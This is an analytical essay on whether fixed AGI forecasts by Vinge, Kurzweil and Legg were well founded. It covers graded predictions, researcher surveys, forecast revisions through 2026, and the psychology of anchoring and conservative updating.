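Vinge went further than the other two in describing what failure would look like. In 1993 he described a case in which hardware stalled in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvements needed. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he told computing professionals not to trust any trend extrapolation "however sophisticated", but to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. In one of his scenarios, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) levelled off. He said that programs would then grow more bloated with less and less benefit and that huge software projects would fail, though simple, regular hardware such as memory and signal-processing chips would probably keep improving.

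In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) he described a scenario in which nobody would manage to write software that exploited the new hardware. Customers would then stop demanding better hardware, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics allowed them to continue. By 2040, elderly nerds would be asking where the Singularity was. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

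Clock speeds leveled off in the mid-2000s, very close to the time he had named in 1993, but because of heat rather than a shortage of design automation. Simple, regular hardware kept improving, as he had expected, but he had thought this would lead to little more than good audio-visual entertainment. Graphics processors, which consist of thousands of small identical units, turned out to be the hardware that neural networks needed.

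Vinge was more accurate about software. In the 2005 talk he listed neural nets among the biological approaches for which the hardware might finally be ready, and suggested that programming could become "training/teaching". That is a fair description of how people have built AI systems since 2012. Demand for advanced chips has also soared. A reader following his list of symptoms would therefore have worried a little in 2005 and become considerably more confident after 2012.

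### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lists predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. He based all three sets on the same model of accelerating progress, so the first two, whose dates have passed, are the best available test of that model.

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 himself. In an earlier attempt, he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. In October 2010 he counted 147, with 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The top two categories together made up 86 per cent.

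Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to mark the same list. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) describes how nine volunteers, one of whom marked every statement, rated 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, did the same exercise. Armstrong repeated it in 2020 for the 2019 list, which he split into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned about 3,000 marks. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

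| Predictions for | Who marked them | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% (and 12% "partially correct") |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from how the predictions' wording is interpreted. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people wore iPods on their sleeves and carried phones in their pockets. He marked "most portable computers will not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He also said his predictions were for decades, not single years, so something due in 2009 could arrive a little later and still be essentially correct.

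Scores also depend on how a grader divides the text. One volunteer pointed to a sentence predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel. The next sentence said that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for an idea that had failed. The grading instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were similarly generous. Graders had to ignore how obvious a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true.

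Luu gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, but he scored a different set of predictions, the Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. His result therefore does not contradict Armstrong's. Armstrong's results are more useful here because he scored two lists from the same book by nearly the same method, and the score fell from 42 to 24 per cent as the forecasts reached further ahead.

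People who discussed the 2019 results suggested that Kurzweil might be right about what will happen but ten years early, which would move AGI from 2029 to 2039, or that he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, which would move it to 2059. Armstrong doubted that any single rule would fit, and the individual marks support him. The five 2019 statements that all the graders marked false concerned lifelike virtual meetings or touch. Kurzweil had also expected carbon-nanotube chips, which nobody was close to selling. But he had predicted that massively parallel neural nets would be in wide use by 2019, which few people would have believed in 1999. Speech recognition and real-time translation apps also arrived, though late. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software.

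That pattern is a problem for his argument, which treated hardware as the predictable part. It still gives some support to the date itself, which is a forecast about what software can do.

The marks should lower confidence in a schedule that runs through 2009 and 2019 to 2029, but by much less than 105 separate failures would, because the predictions are not independent. If convincing virtual reality fails to appear, the predictions about phone calls, meetings and medical examinations that rely on it fail too.

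### Legg's intermediate steps

Legg made fewer intermediate forecasts, and they are easier to score. If Gato counts as the proto-AGI he predicted, it came more than two years late. If AGI was coming by 2028, a proto-AGI by 2019 was fairly likely but not necessary, so its absence should have reduced his odds on the 2028 date by about a third.

His 2009 guess that machine learning would supply a stand-in for the cortex within ten years did better. He had named lines of work that might lead there, including deep belief networks, liquid computation and slow feature analysis. By 2019 large neural networks were generating coherent paragraphs, but they used the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, which belonged to none of the families he had listed. This outcome supports the argument that growing computing power would lead to some scalable algorithm, but counts against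 anyone who thought he knew which one.

In the 2011 interview he was also asked what milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years. He named a machine that could learn to play a wide range of games from the screen and transfer its understanding from one game to another. In 2015 DeepMind, which he had co-founded, published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels, and in 2020 its Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. But both had to learn every game from scratch. Transfer, the part of the milestone that bears on general intelligence, took longer and was still weak in Gato. Someone who counted the 2015 program as reaching the milestone would have expected AGI by 2020.

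### How the news ran, period by period

The last AI winter is a weak test of Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates. It ran from the late 1980s into the 1990s, so Vinge chose his window in the middle of it and Kurzweil chose his date near its end. A forecaster who picks a date during a slump has already allowed for the slump. The quiet period that came after their forecasts was the 2000s.

During that decade, someone who accepted Kurzweil's argument and followed the evidence carefully would have moved the date slightly later, because clock speeds stalled and his predictions for 2009 did poorly. A Bayes factor of about 0.7 against 2029 seems fair. Legg had less reason to change his date. Supercomputer performance stayed on his trend, and in 2009 he had just read that graphics cards could train neural networks about a hundred times faster.

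Between 2012 and 2019 deep learning went from recognising photographs to beating the world's best players at Go. This progress supported all three arguments, especially Vinge's, because he had named software as the most likely reason for failure. Deep learning was roughly the algorithm Legg had been waiting for, but the absence of a proto-AGI partly offset this support for his argument.

Language models from 2020 onwards mattered more, because a single system could handle thousands of kinds of task without separate training for each. That is much closer to what "general" means in AGI than a program that excels at one game. A forecaster who had worried that deep learning would produce only narrow experts should have moved their AGI date much earlier.

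The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about how fast AI has progressed. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts and other people's against eighteen months of results. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI agents would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Agents reached that level in April. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate about halfway between that one and the older, slower one, but the faster rate continued.

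Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. By October 2026 OpenAI had claimed to have solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

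Some of the other November results are less secure. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that two classes of algebraic problem differ, a question open since 1979. Anthropic admitted that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statement matched the mathematical claim. VentureBeat adds that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. It also says Legg "quietly" moved his timeline forward on 25 November, which agrees with Inc. Russia's account of his revision.

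These results are strong evidence that progress is fast, but weaker evidence about the ordinary abilities that Legg's minimal AGI requires. A Bayes factor of two or three in favor of AGI by 2028 is reasonable, and ten would be hard to defend.

### Neutral for whom?

The news was clearly not always neutral. Whether it could have cancelled out overall depends on how likely the boom was if AGI comes late. Two imaginary forecasters, a doubter and a believer in scale, both start from Legg's 2011 percentiles and assign the same probabilities to the news if AGI arrives by 2028. The doubter thinks a boom would be unlikely unless AGI were near, while the believer in scale expects a boom either way. The probabilities they assign to the news are guesses.

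| News | If AGI comes by 2028 | If later or never, for the doubter | If later or never, for the believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning works and improves with scale, by 2019 | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| No proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Fluent general language models by 2024 | 80% | 35% | 60% |
| Agents and mathematics at the pace of 2025 and 2026 | 60% | 20% | 35% |

Dividing the percentages gives the Bayes factors, which together come to about 8.7 for the doubter and 1.8 for the believer. Combining them with the survival update gives each forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2028.

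| At the end of | Waiting alone | The doubter | The believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2019 | 43% | 48% | 37% |
| 2024 | 24% | 47% | 25% |
| 2026 | 13% | 56% | 21% |

The doubter could honestly have given an interviewer about 50 per cent at any of these points before 2026, because the years without AGI lowered her probability, the boom raised it, and the two effects happened to balance. The believer saw the same events, but her probability should have fallen to half its original value by 2024.

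Legg's numbers resemble the doubter's, although he reasons more like the believer. He had argued that growth in computing and data would lead to scalable algorithms, and he told Patel that unexpected research problems might delay AGI past 2028. Such a delay would come after the boom, so the boom itself can do little to rule it out. On this reading, his credence should have fallen in the early 2020s and recovered only when the pace of 2025 and 2026 gave him a reason to favor 2028 over 2032. His public statements show no such dip.

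On his narrower 2009 curve, the same news would leave the doubter at about 74 per cent and the believer at about 38, and his 65 is between the two. He may also have known more than the public, because he worked at one of the leading laboratories and saw some results early. Private evidence of that kind would have to favour 2028 over the early 2030s, not just confirm that AI was improving.

The evidence since the 1990s has weakened Kurzweil's argument but made his date more plausible. The growth in computing per dollar that he relied on slowed soon after he published, and most of his predictions for 2019 failed. But spending by others supplied the computing power anyway, and software advanced faster than nearly everyone but him had expected. A forecaster in his position could reasonably consider AGI by 2029 much more likely than she did in 2010. But she would be relying on evidence from the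 past few years and on a different argument from the one in his 1999 book, and neither comes close to justifying "certainly".

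## How did other dated forecasts fare on the same evidence?

Most people who have forecast human-level AI more than once have moved their dates earlier in response to the same evidence, and some now give dates close to those Legg and Kurzweil already held. AI researchers as a group have also moved their dates earlier, but they started with much later ones and have not yet come as close.

### Surveys of researchers

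The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks them when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) calls high-level machine intelligence, and when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the year at which respondents' combined forecast reached 50 per cent. The 2016 and 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest round.

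| Survey round | High-level machine intelligence | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2059, although the transformer and GPT-3 both appeared in between. The respondents had taken some account of this progress, since people who gave the machines the same chance of arriving every year should have moved their date to 2067. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date moved twelve years earlier.

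To produce the combined forecast, AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 2060 for the 2022 round, so a gap of a year or two between rounds means very little. Because different people answer each time, a change in the date may also partly reflect who replied.

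The wording of the question matters even more. In the December 2024 round, the forecast dates for the two questions in the table were 56 years apart, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job. Nobody has fully explained the gap. But both dates have moved earlier in every round since 2022, so the direction is more trustworthy than any particular year.

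*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050. The December 2024 respondents gave roughly the same dates. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, but someone who compared only these two could conclude that a decade of deep learning had hardly changed expert opinion.

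For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the relevant conferences. The answers also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer poll by the publication Cybernews, which surveyed only 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, so the median forecast is a little after 2028. The poll's definition of AGI was easier to satisfy, because the system only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

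The forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability distribution, has run two AGI questions since 2020. A "weakly general AI" has to pass a modest Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a few other tests. The "first general AI system" must also assemble a complicated model car, so that question depends on robotics too. The median for weakly general AI fell from about 2042 to the late 2020s in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT. The median for the first general system was around mid-century or later in 2020 and had reached the early 2030s by 2023. After these large revisions, both medians stayed nearly the same for more than three years, while the survival update alone would have moved them later.

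### Forecasters who moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, publishes changes to its forecasts several times a year. In April 2025 its AI 2027 scenario had AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group considered this the most likely path, though its median dates were later. In May Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario, moved his forecast later after readers criticised the model, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025).

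The group had rebuilt the model by December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the meantime. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported the new forecast as autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

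Forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs. Kokotajlo had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

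The main cause was a report that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published on 5 November. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Some people who follow these forecasts did not accept the new dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thought many people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed-up for months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that benchmark trends mislead the forecasters. He cited data showing that the AI systems OpenAI and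 Google use in their own work manage much shorter tasks than the forecasters' curves imply. At OpenAI the gap widened between June and October.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 per cent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45 per cent. The first change corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 0.53. The same factor would have taken Legg from 50 to about 35 per cent, yet in December 2025 he was still at 50. The two forecasts are of different events, and Legg may have expected less from 2025 than Greenblatt did. Still, Greenblatt is well informed, and he judged that year's evidence to count considerably against a date near 2028.

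### Hassabis's round trip

Hassabis's forecast date for AGI moved further away during 2025 before it came closer again, although the three dates that Tom's Guide lists make it look as if it came steadily closer. In January 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away", or between 2028 and 2030 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). By December he was saying five to ten years. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him giving the same figure at Davos in January 2026, and then "2030 plus or minus a year" at Stanford a few months later. In October he gave two to three years.

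His window therefore moved several years later during 2025, then several years earlier during 2026, and ended inside his original window. Someone who heard only the January 2025 and October 2026 interviews would think he had hardly changed his mind. The exact path is uncertain because publications disagree about what he said in between, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes. The Wall Street Journal, for instance, reported that earlier in 2026 he gave an estimate of three to five years.

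Hassabis also means something more demanding by AGI than Legg's minimal version. At Davos he said it would need every human cognitive ability, including the creativity that produced general relativity, as well as physical skill. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's theory. Legg counts such achievements as full AGI, which he does not expect before about 2031. If Hassabis had the same standard in mind in October, he is now at least two years more optimistic than Legg. Newspapers can quote both men as saying "2028" even though they mean different things by AGI.

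According to Tom's Guide, he told Axios that he partly meant his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously. That does not make his dates insincere, but anyone using them as evidence should allow for it.

### How much the agreement is worth

People who once disagreed with Legg but now forecast a date near his support his forecast only to the extent that they reached theirs independently. Suppose each of ten forecasters is twice as likely to settle on 2028 if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. If they reasoned separately from separate evidence, their Bayes factors multiply to 1,024, which would raise a 50 per cent probability of AGI by 2028 to 99.9 per cent. If all ten read the same report and reacted to it in the same way, the combined factor is 2, which would raise that probability only to 67 per cent.

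The people who moved in November were much closer to the second case. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world and METR's report as their most influential new evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, are both among the most alarmed and are married to each other. Hardly any of them could check the report's data, because Anthropic had redacted the most important part, saying that publishing it would help competitors. Cotra called for much better concrete evidence. If METR misjudged the pace, nearly everyone who relied on its report will have made the same mistake.

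Legg changed his mind twenty days after METR published, so his change may not be independent of METR's. His agreement with Hassabis is also weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because the two founded a company together and still work there.

Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In August the AI Futures forecasters estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating three quantities: the length of task that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same answer. But he and his colleagues had chosen the settings for each method. They had tried to do so before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

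Todd's comparison of forecasts gives a better reason to take the shorter dates seriously. Over eighteen months, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders, a group that includes Legg and Hassabis, did best, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons you would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. But those questions were about benchmark scores and revenue over a year or two, and a good record on them is weaker evidence about when a system will have every ordinary human ability.

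Agreement among forecasters, even if they reached it independently, would not show whether Legg's 2028 date was right. In 2016 the surveyed researchers put high-level machine intelligence 33 years after his date, and in 2026 many prominent forecasters put something like it within a year or two of 2028. Judged by their opinions, his unchanged forecast would have been wrong in 2016 and right in 2026.

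### Dates that have expired

Distinguished researchers have agreed on near dates before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". The same year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1988 Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes all four.

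The misses don't count equally against the forecasters. Good allowed for a miss by saying only that his machine was more likely than not, whereas Simon's "will be capable" did not. Minsky named no year, and the website's 1997 deadline depends on counting a generation as thirty years.

Moravec's forecast is the most relevant to the three fixed dates because he used the same kind of argument. He extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain and expected humanlike machines to follow. The hardware trend held, as the website acknowledges, but in 2010 there was nothing close to a humanlike machine. Kurzweil and Legg allowed more time for software, but Moravec's forecast, the most prominent earlier version of the argument, had failed by the time Legg had held his date for a year.

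### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

A list of famous failures can't show how often AI forecasts fail, because it leaves out the successes and the forecasts still open. Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the marking of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala took a more systematic approach in their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 AI predictions, published between 1950 and 2012, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single median year and compared how far ahead the forecasters were looking.

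More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing. The predicted dates differed by decades, and the predictions that had already expired looked much like those that had not. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which became the paper's best-known result but was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their public data did not classify people as experts. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert judgement rather than a model or some other method, and they agreed with her. The finding about 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it does depend on which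 forecasts entered the database. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who think the question is premature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises a similar worry that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI.

Legg's forecast was ordinary when he made it in December 2009. The year 2028 was then about nineteen years away, in the middle of the most common range. Simon's twenty years and Moravec's twenty-two fall in the same range. Kurzweil was unusual in looking thirty years ahead in 1999, when a typical forecaster would have named a year between 2014 and 2024.

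### The forecasts people stop quoting

If enough people each name a year, some will look prescient at any given moment. Suppose that in 1999 sixty people who know nothing about AI each name a different year from 2000 to 2059. By the end of 2026, 27 of the dates have passed. If informed opinion has by then settled on 2027 to 2031, five of the sixty will have named a year in that range. If 80% of people change their date at some point, on average one of these five will have kept the same date throughout, and interviewers will seek that person out.

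Nobody in this story has any insight, yet a man still ends up with a fixed date that experts have come to favor. Finding someone like him afterwards is therefore almost no evidence of skill. If you had instead picked one of the sixty in 1999 and followed only her, she would have had a one in twelve chance of holding a date that experts later favored by luck. If a skilled forecaster would manage this half the time, her success would be evidence of skill with a Bayes factor of 6.

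Kurzweil is closer to a forecaster picked in advance. He was already famous for his 2029 date when most researchers thought it absurd, and critics were tracking his record long before opinion moved toward his view. Legg became well known for co-founding DeepMind, and journalists would have asked for his date whatever it was. But people looking for unchanged AGI dates find these two and Vinge partly because their dates haven't passed yet. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, wrote in 2005 that he would be surprised if genuinely intelligent machines took more than fifteen years. His wording is almost the same as Vinge's, but his deadline was 2020, and few people mention it now.

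The same selection can happen within one person's record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists Vinge's forecast as having failed in 2023, the date in his abstract. People who quote his 2030 date leave out the earlier one.

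## How can a robust forecast be told from an anchored one?

A forecaster who already has a great deal of evidence should barely change their estimate when a little more arrives, so a date that never changes may mean that its author had good grounds for it from the start. Philosophers call a credence resilient when further evidence would change it very little, a property that Brian Skyrms analysed in 1977. Two people can hold the same credence with different resilience. If both give a claim a 50 per cent chance, one might drop the figure after an hour's reading while the other keeps it for years.

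### Four people who say 50 per cent

Suppose four people want to predict whether a bent coin will land heads on its next toss, but don't know how bent it is. They all use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. Each has watched a different number of tosses, but half of those tosses landed heads in each case, so all four say 50 per cent. They then watch the same ten tosses, and eight land heads.

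| Tosses already seen | Forecast before | Forecast after 8 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 50% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50.3% |

The person who had seen 1,000 tosses counted the ten new ones just as the others did, but they made almost no difference to her estimate. Somebody who knew only that she had said 50 per cent twice couldn't tell her apart from a person who had stopped watching.

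Kurzweil could claim that his forecast is robust. He had nearly a century of data on the price of computing when he chose 2029 as his AGI date, so a few bad years for chips might change his estimate no more than ten extra coin tosses would change an estimate based on a thousand.

The comparison fails because AGI arrives only once. The probability of AGI by 2028 must end at 0 or 100 per cent, so it cannot stay at 50 indefinitely, however strong the early evidence. A forecaster can have a resilient opinion about how AI develops, but that opinion will usually require her to change her forecast for a fixed deadline as time passes. At the end of 2011, Legg's 50 per cent by 2028 implied a chance of about 4 per cent a year. If his evidence for that rate had been so strong that nothing since could change it, he would now give AGI about an 8 per cent chance of arriving in the two remaining years.

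Strong evidence can justify keeping a forecast year unchanged only if it is evidence about the year itself. A passenger who trusts the railway timetable doesn't doubt the nine o'clock train because the platform is empty at ten to nine. Kurzweil treated the growth of computing as something like a timetable. A trend that had lasted ninety years was reasonable evidence about future computers, but much weaker evidence about when somebody would write the software for AGI.

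A forecaster can also tell people how resilient her number is. She might say that she gives AGI by 2028 a 50 per cent chance, and that after another month of study she would expect to be between 45 and 55, or instead between 20 and 80. If she said 50 again a year later, her readers could then judge whether the lack of change was to be expected. Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge gave no such estimate, so we have to infer how resilient their forecasts were from what they did.

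Rounding makes it harder to tell a robust forecast from an anchored one. A person whose credence moves between 46 and 54 per cent will probably say "50-50" every time. This may explain some of the constancy in Legg's forecast. But rounding can't hide a fall to 25 per cent, which is roughly what someone who shared his 2011 percentiles and his confidence in scale should have reached by the end of 2024.

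### Why people stay put when they should move

In the experiment that made anchoring famous, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for the percentage itself. People who saw 10 gave a median answer of 25 per cent, and people who saw 65 gave 45 per cent. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

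Legg started from his own calculation, but people anchor on their own calculations too. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same product starting from 1. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. When Legg worked out his beliefs in 2009, the most likely year was 2025, which he had already been predicting. He may have been right both times, but we would expect the same result if he had adjusted a familiar number too little.

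Anchoring also makes ranges too narrow. When researchers ask people for a range with only a 1 per cent chance that the truth lies below it and a 1 per cent chance that it lies above, the truth falls outside the range about 30 per cent of the time. People apparently start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. Shulman's complaint about Legg's eighteen-year window fits this pattern.

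But these tasks took seconds or minutes, while Legg had years to redo his forecast from scratch. The experiments show how much a first number can affect an answer, but not how long the effect lasts.

Another line of research studies people who revise their estimates, but too little. In its standard task, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. You pick a bag at random, draw a chip twelve times, putting it back each time, and get eight reds and four blues. Each red multiplies the odds that you have the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue divides them by 7/3. The four extra reds give a Bayes factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the probability that you have the mostly red bag is 97 per cent.

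Most people's answers are well below that. The psychologist Ward Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he estimated that people need between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. At that rate, their answers for the two bags would fall between 66 and 84 per cent.

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people revised their probabilities less than the evidence warranted. The shortfall was smallest when each observation was weak evidence, and it did not shrink as observations accumulated. If the same holds for AI, forecasters may respond fairly well to frequent minor news but too little to rare big events, such as the first language models that could do thousands of kinds of task. A defender of the forecasters would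 reply that people in the laboratory know exactly how many red chips each bag holds, while nobody knows how likely a good language model is if AGI is still thirty years away, so it is reasonable to discount such evidence somewhat.

Conservatism cannot fully explain a forecast that stays at 50 per cent, because a conservative person underweights good and bad news alike. The believer in scale from the earlier calculation, who starts from Legg's 2011 percentiles and reasons much as he does, should be at 21 per cent by the end of 2026. If she gave every piece of evidence half its proper weight, she would be at 34 per cent, and at one-fifth weight she would be at 43 per cent. To stay at 50 per cent or above, she would have to count the good news more fully than the years without AGI.

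### Experts who discount only the bad news

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost twenty years collecting political experts' predictions, found people who did this. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* outlines his method, which followed experts in real time as events seemed to confirm or contradict their forecasts. Before an event, the experts said how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely each outcome would be if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Tetlock called these answers reputational bets, because with Bayes' rule they fix in advance how much confidence the expert should gain or lose.

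Tetlock divided the experts by their style of thinking. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, and foxes piece together many smaller ones. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, foxes who were surprised by an outcome changed their confidence by about 59 per cent of the amount their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. When the experts turned out to be right, foxes moved 60 per cent of the required amount and hedgehogs 80 per cent, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the same book. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

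Suppose an expert is 80 per cent confident in her view, and then an event occurs that she had said was three times as likely under the rival view. Her confidence should fall to 57 per cent. A typical hedgehog would fall only to 76, and a typical fox to 67. If the next event is three times as likely under her own view, her confidence should return to 80. The fox ends close to that, at 78, but the hedgehog ends at 87. A few more rounds of mixed news would make the hedgehog almost certain.

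Legg and Kurzweil both argue from one big idea, the growth of computing, so they are closer to Tetlock's hedgehogs. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs with expert knowledge did notably badly on long-term forecasts, and that the experts most prominent in the media also tended to be the most overconfident. However, Tetlock scored people on many questions, and a hedgehog whose one idea happens to be correct may do extremely well on the question it covers. His experts also had little at stake. Collins notes in a separate review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that many of their answers were probably off the top of the head and that nobody faced public shaming for them.

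Public stakes could make a forecaster more careful or more defensive. The economists Prendergast and Stole (1996) model the defensive case in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, where a manager makes a series of investment decisions while other people judge how good he is at learning. At first he exaggerates what he knows, because a fast learner would act boldly on private information. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information calls for it, since a change would suggest that his earlier information had been poor. He behaves this way only because of what people would infer, as he has no taste for stability and the change itself costs him nothing.

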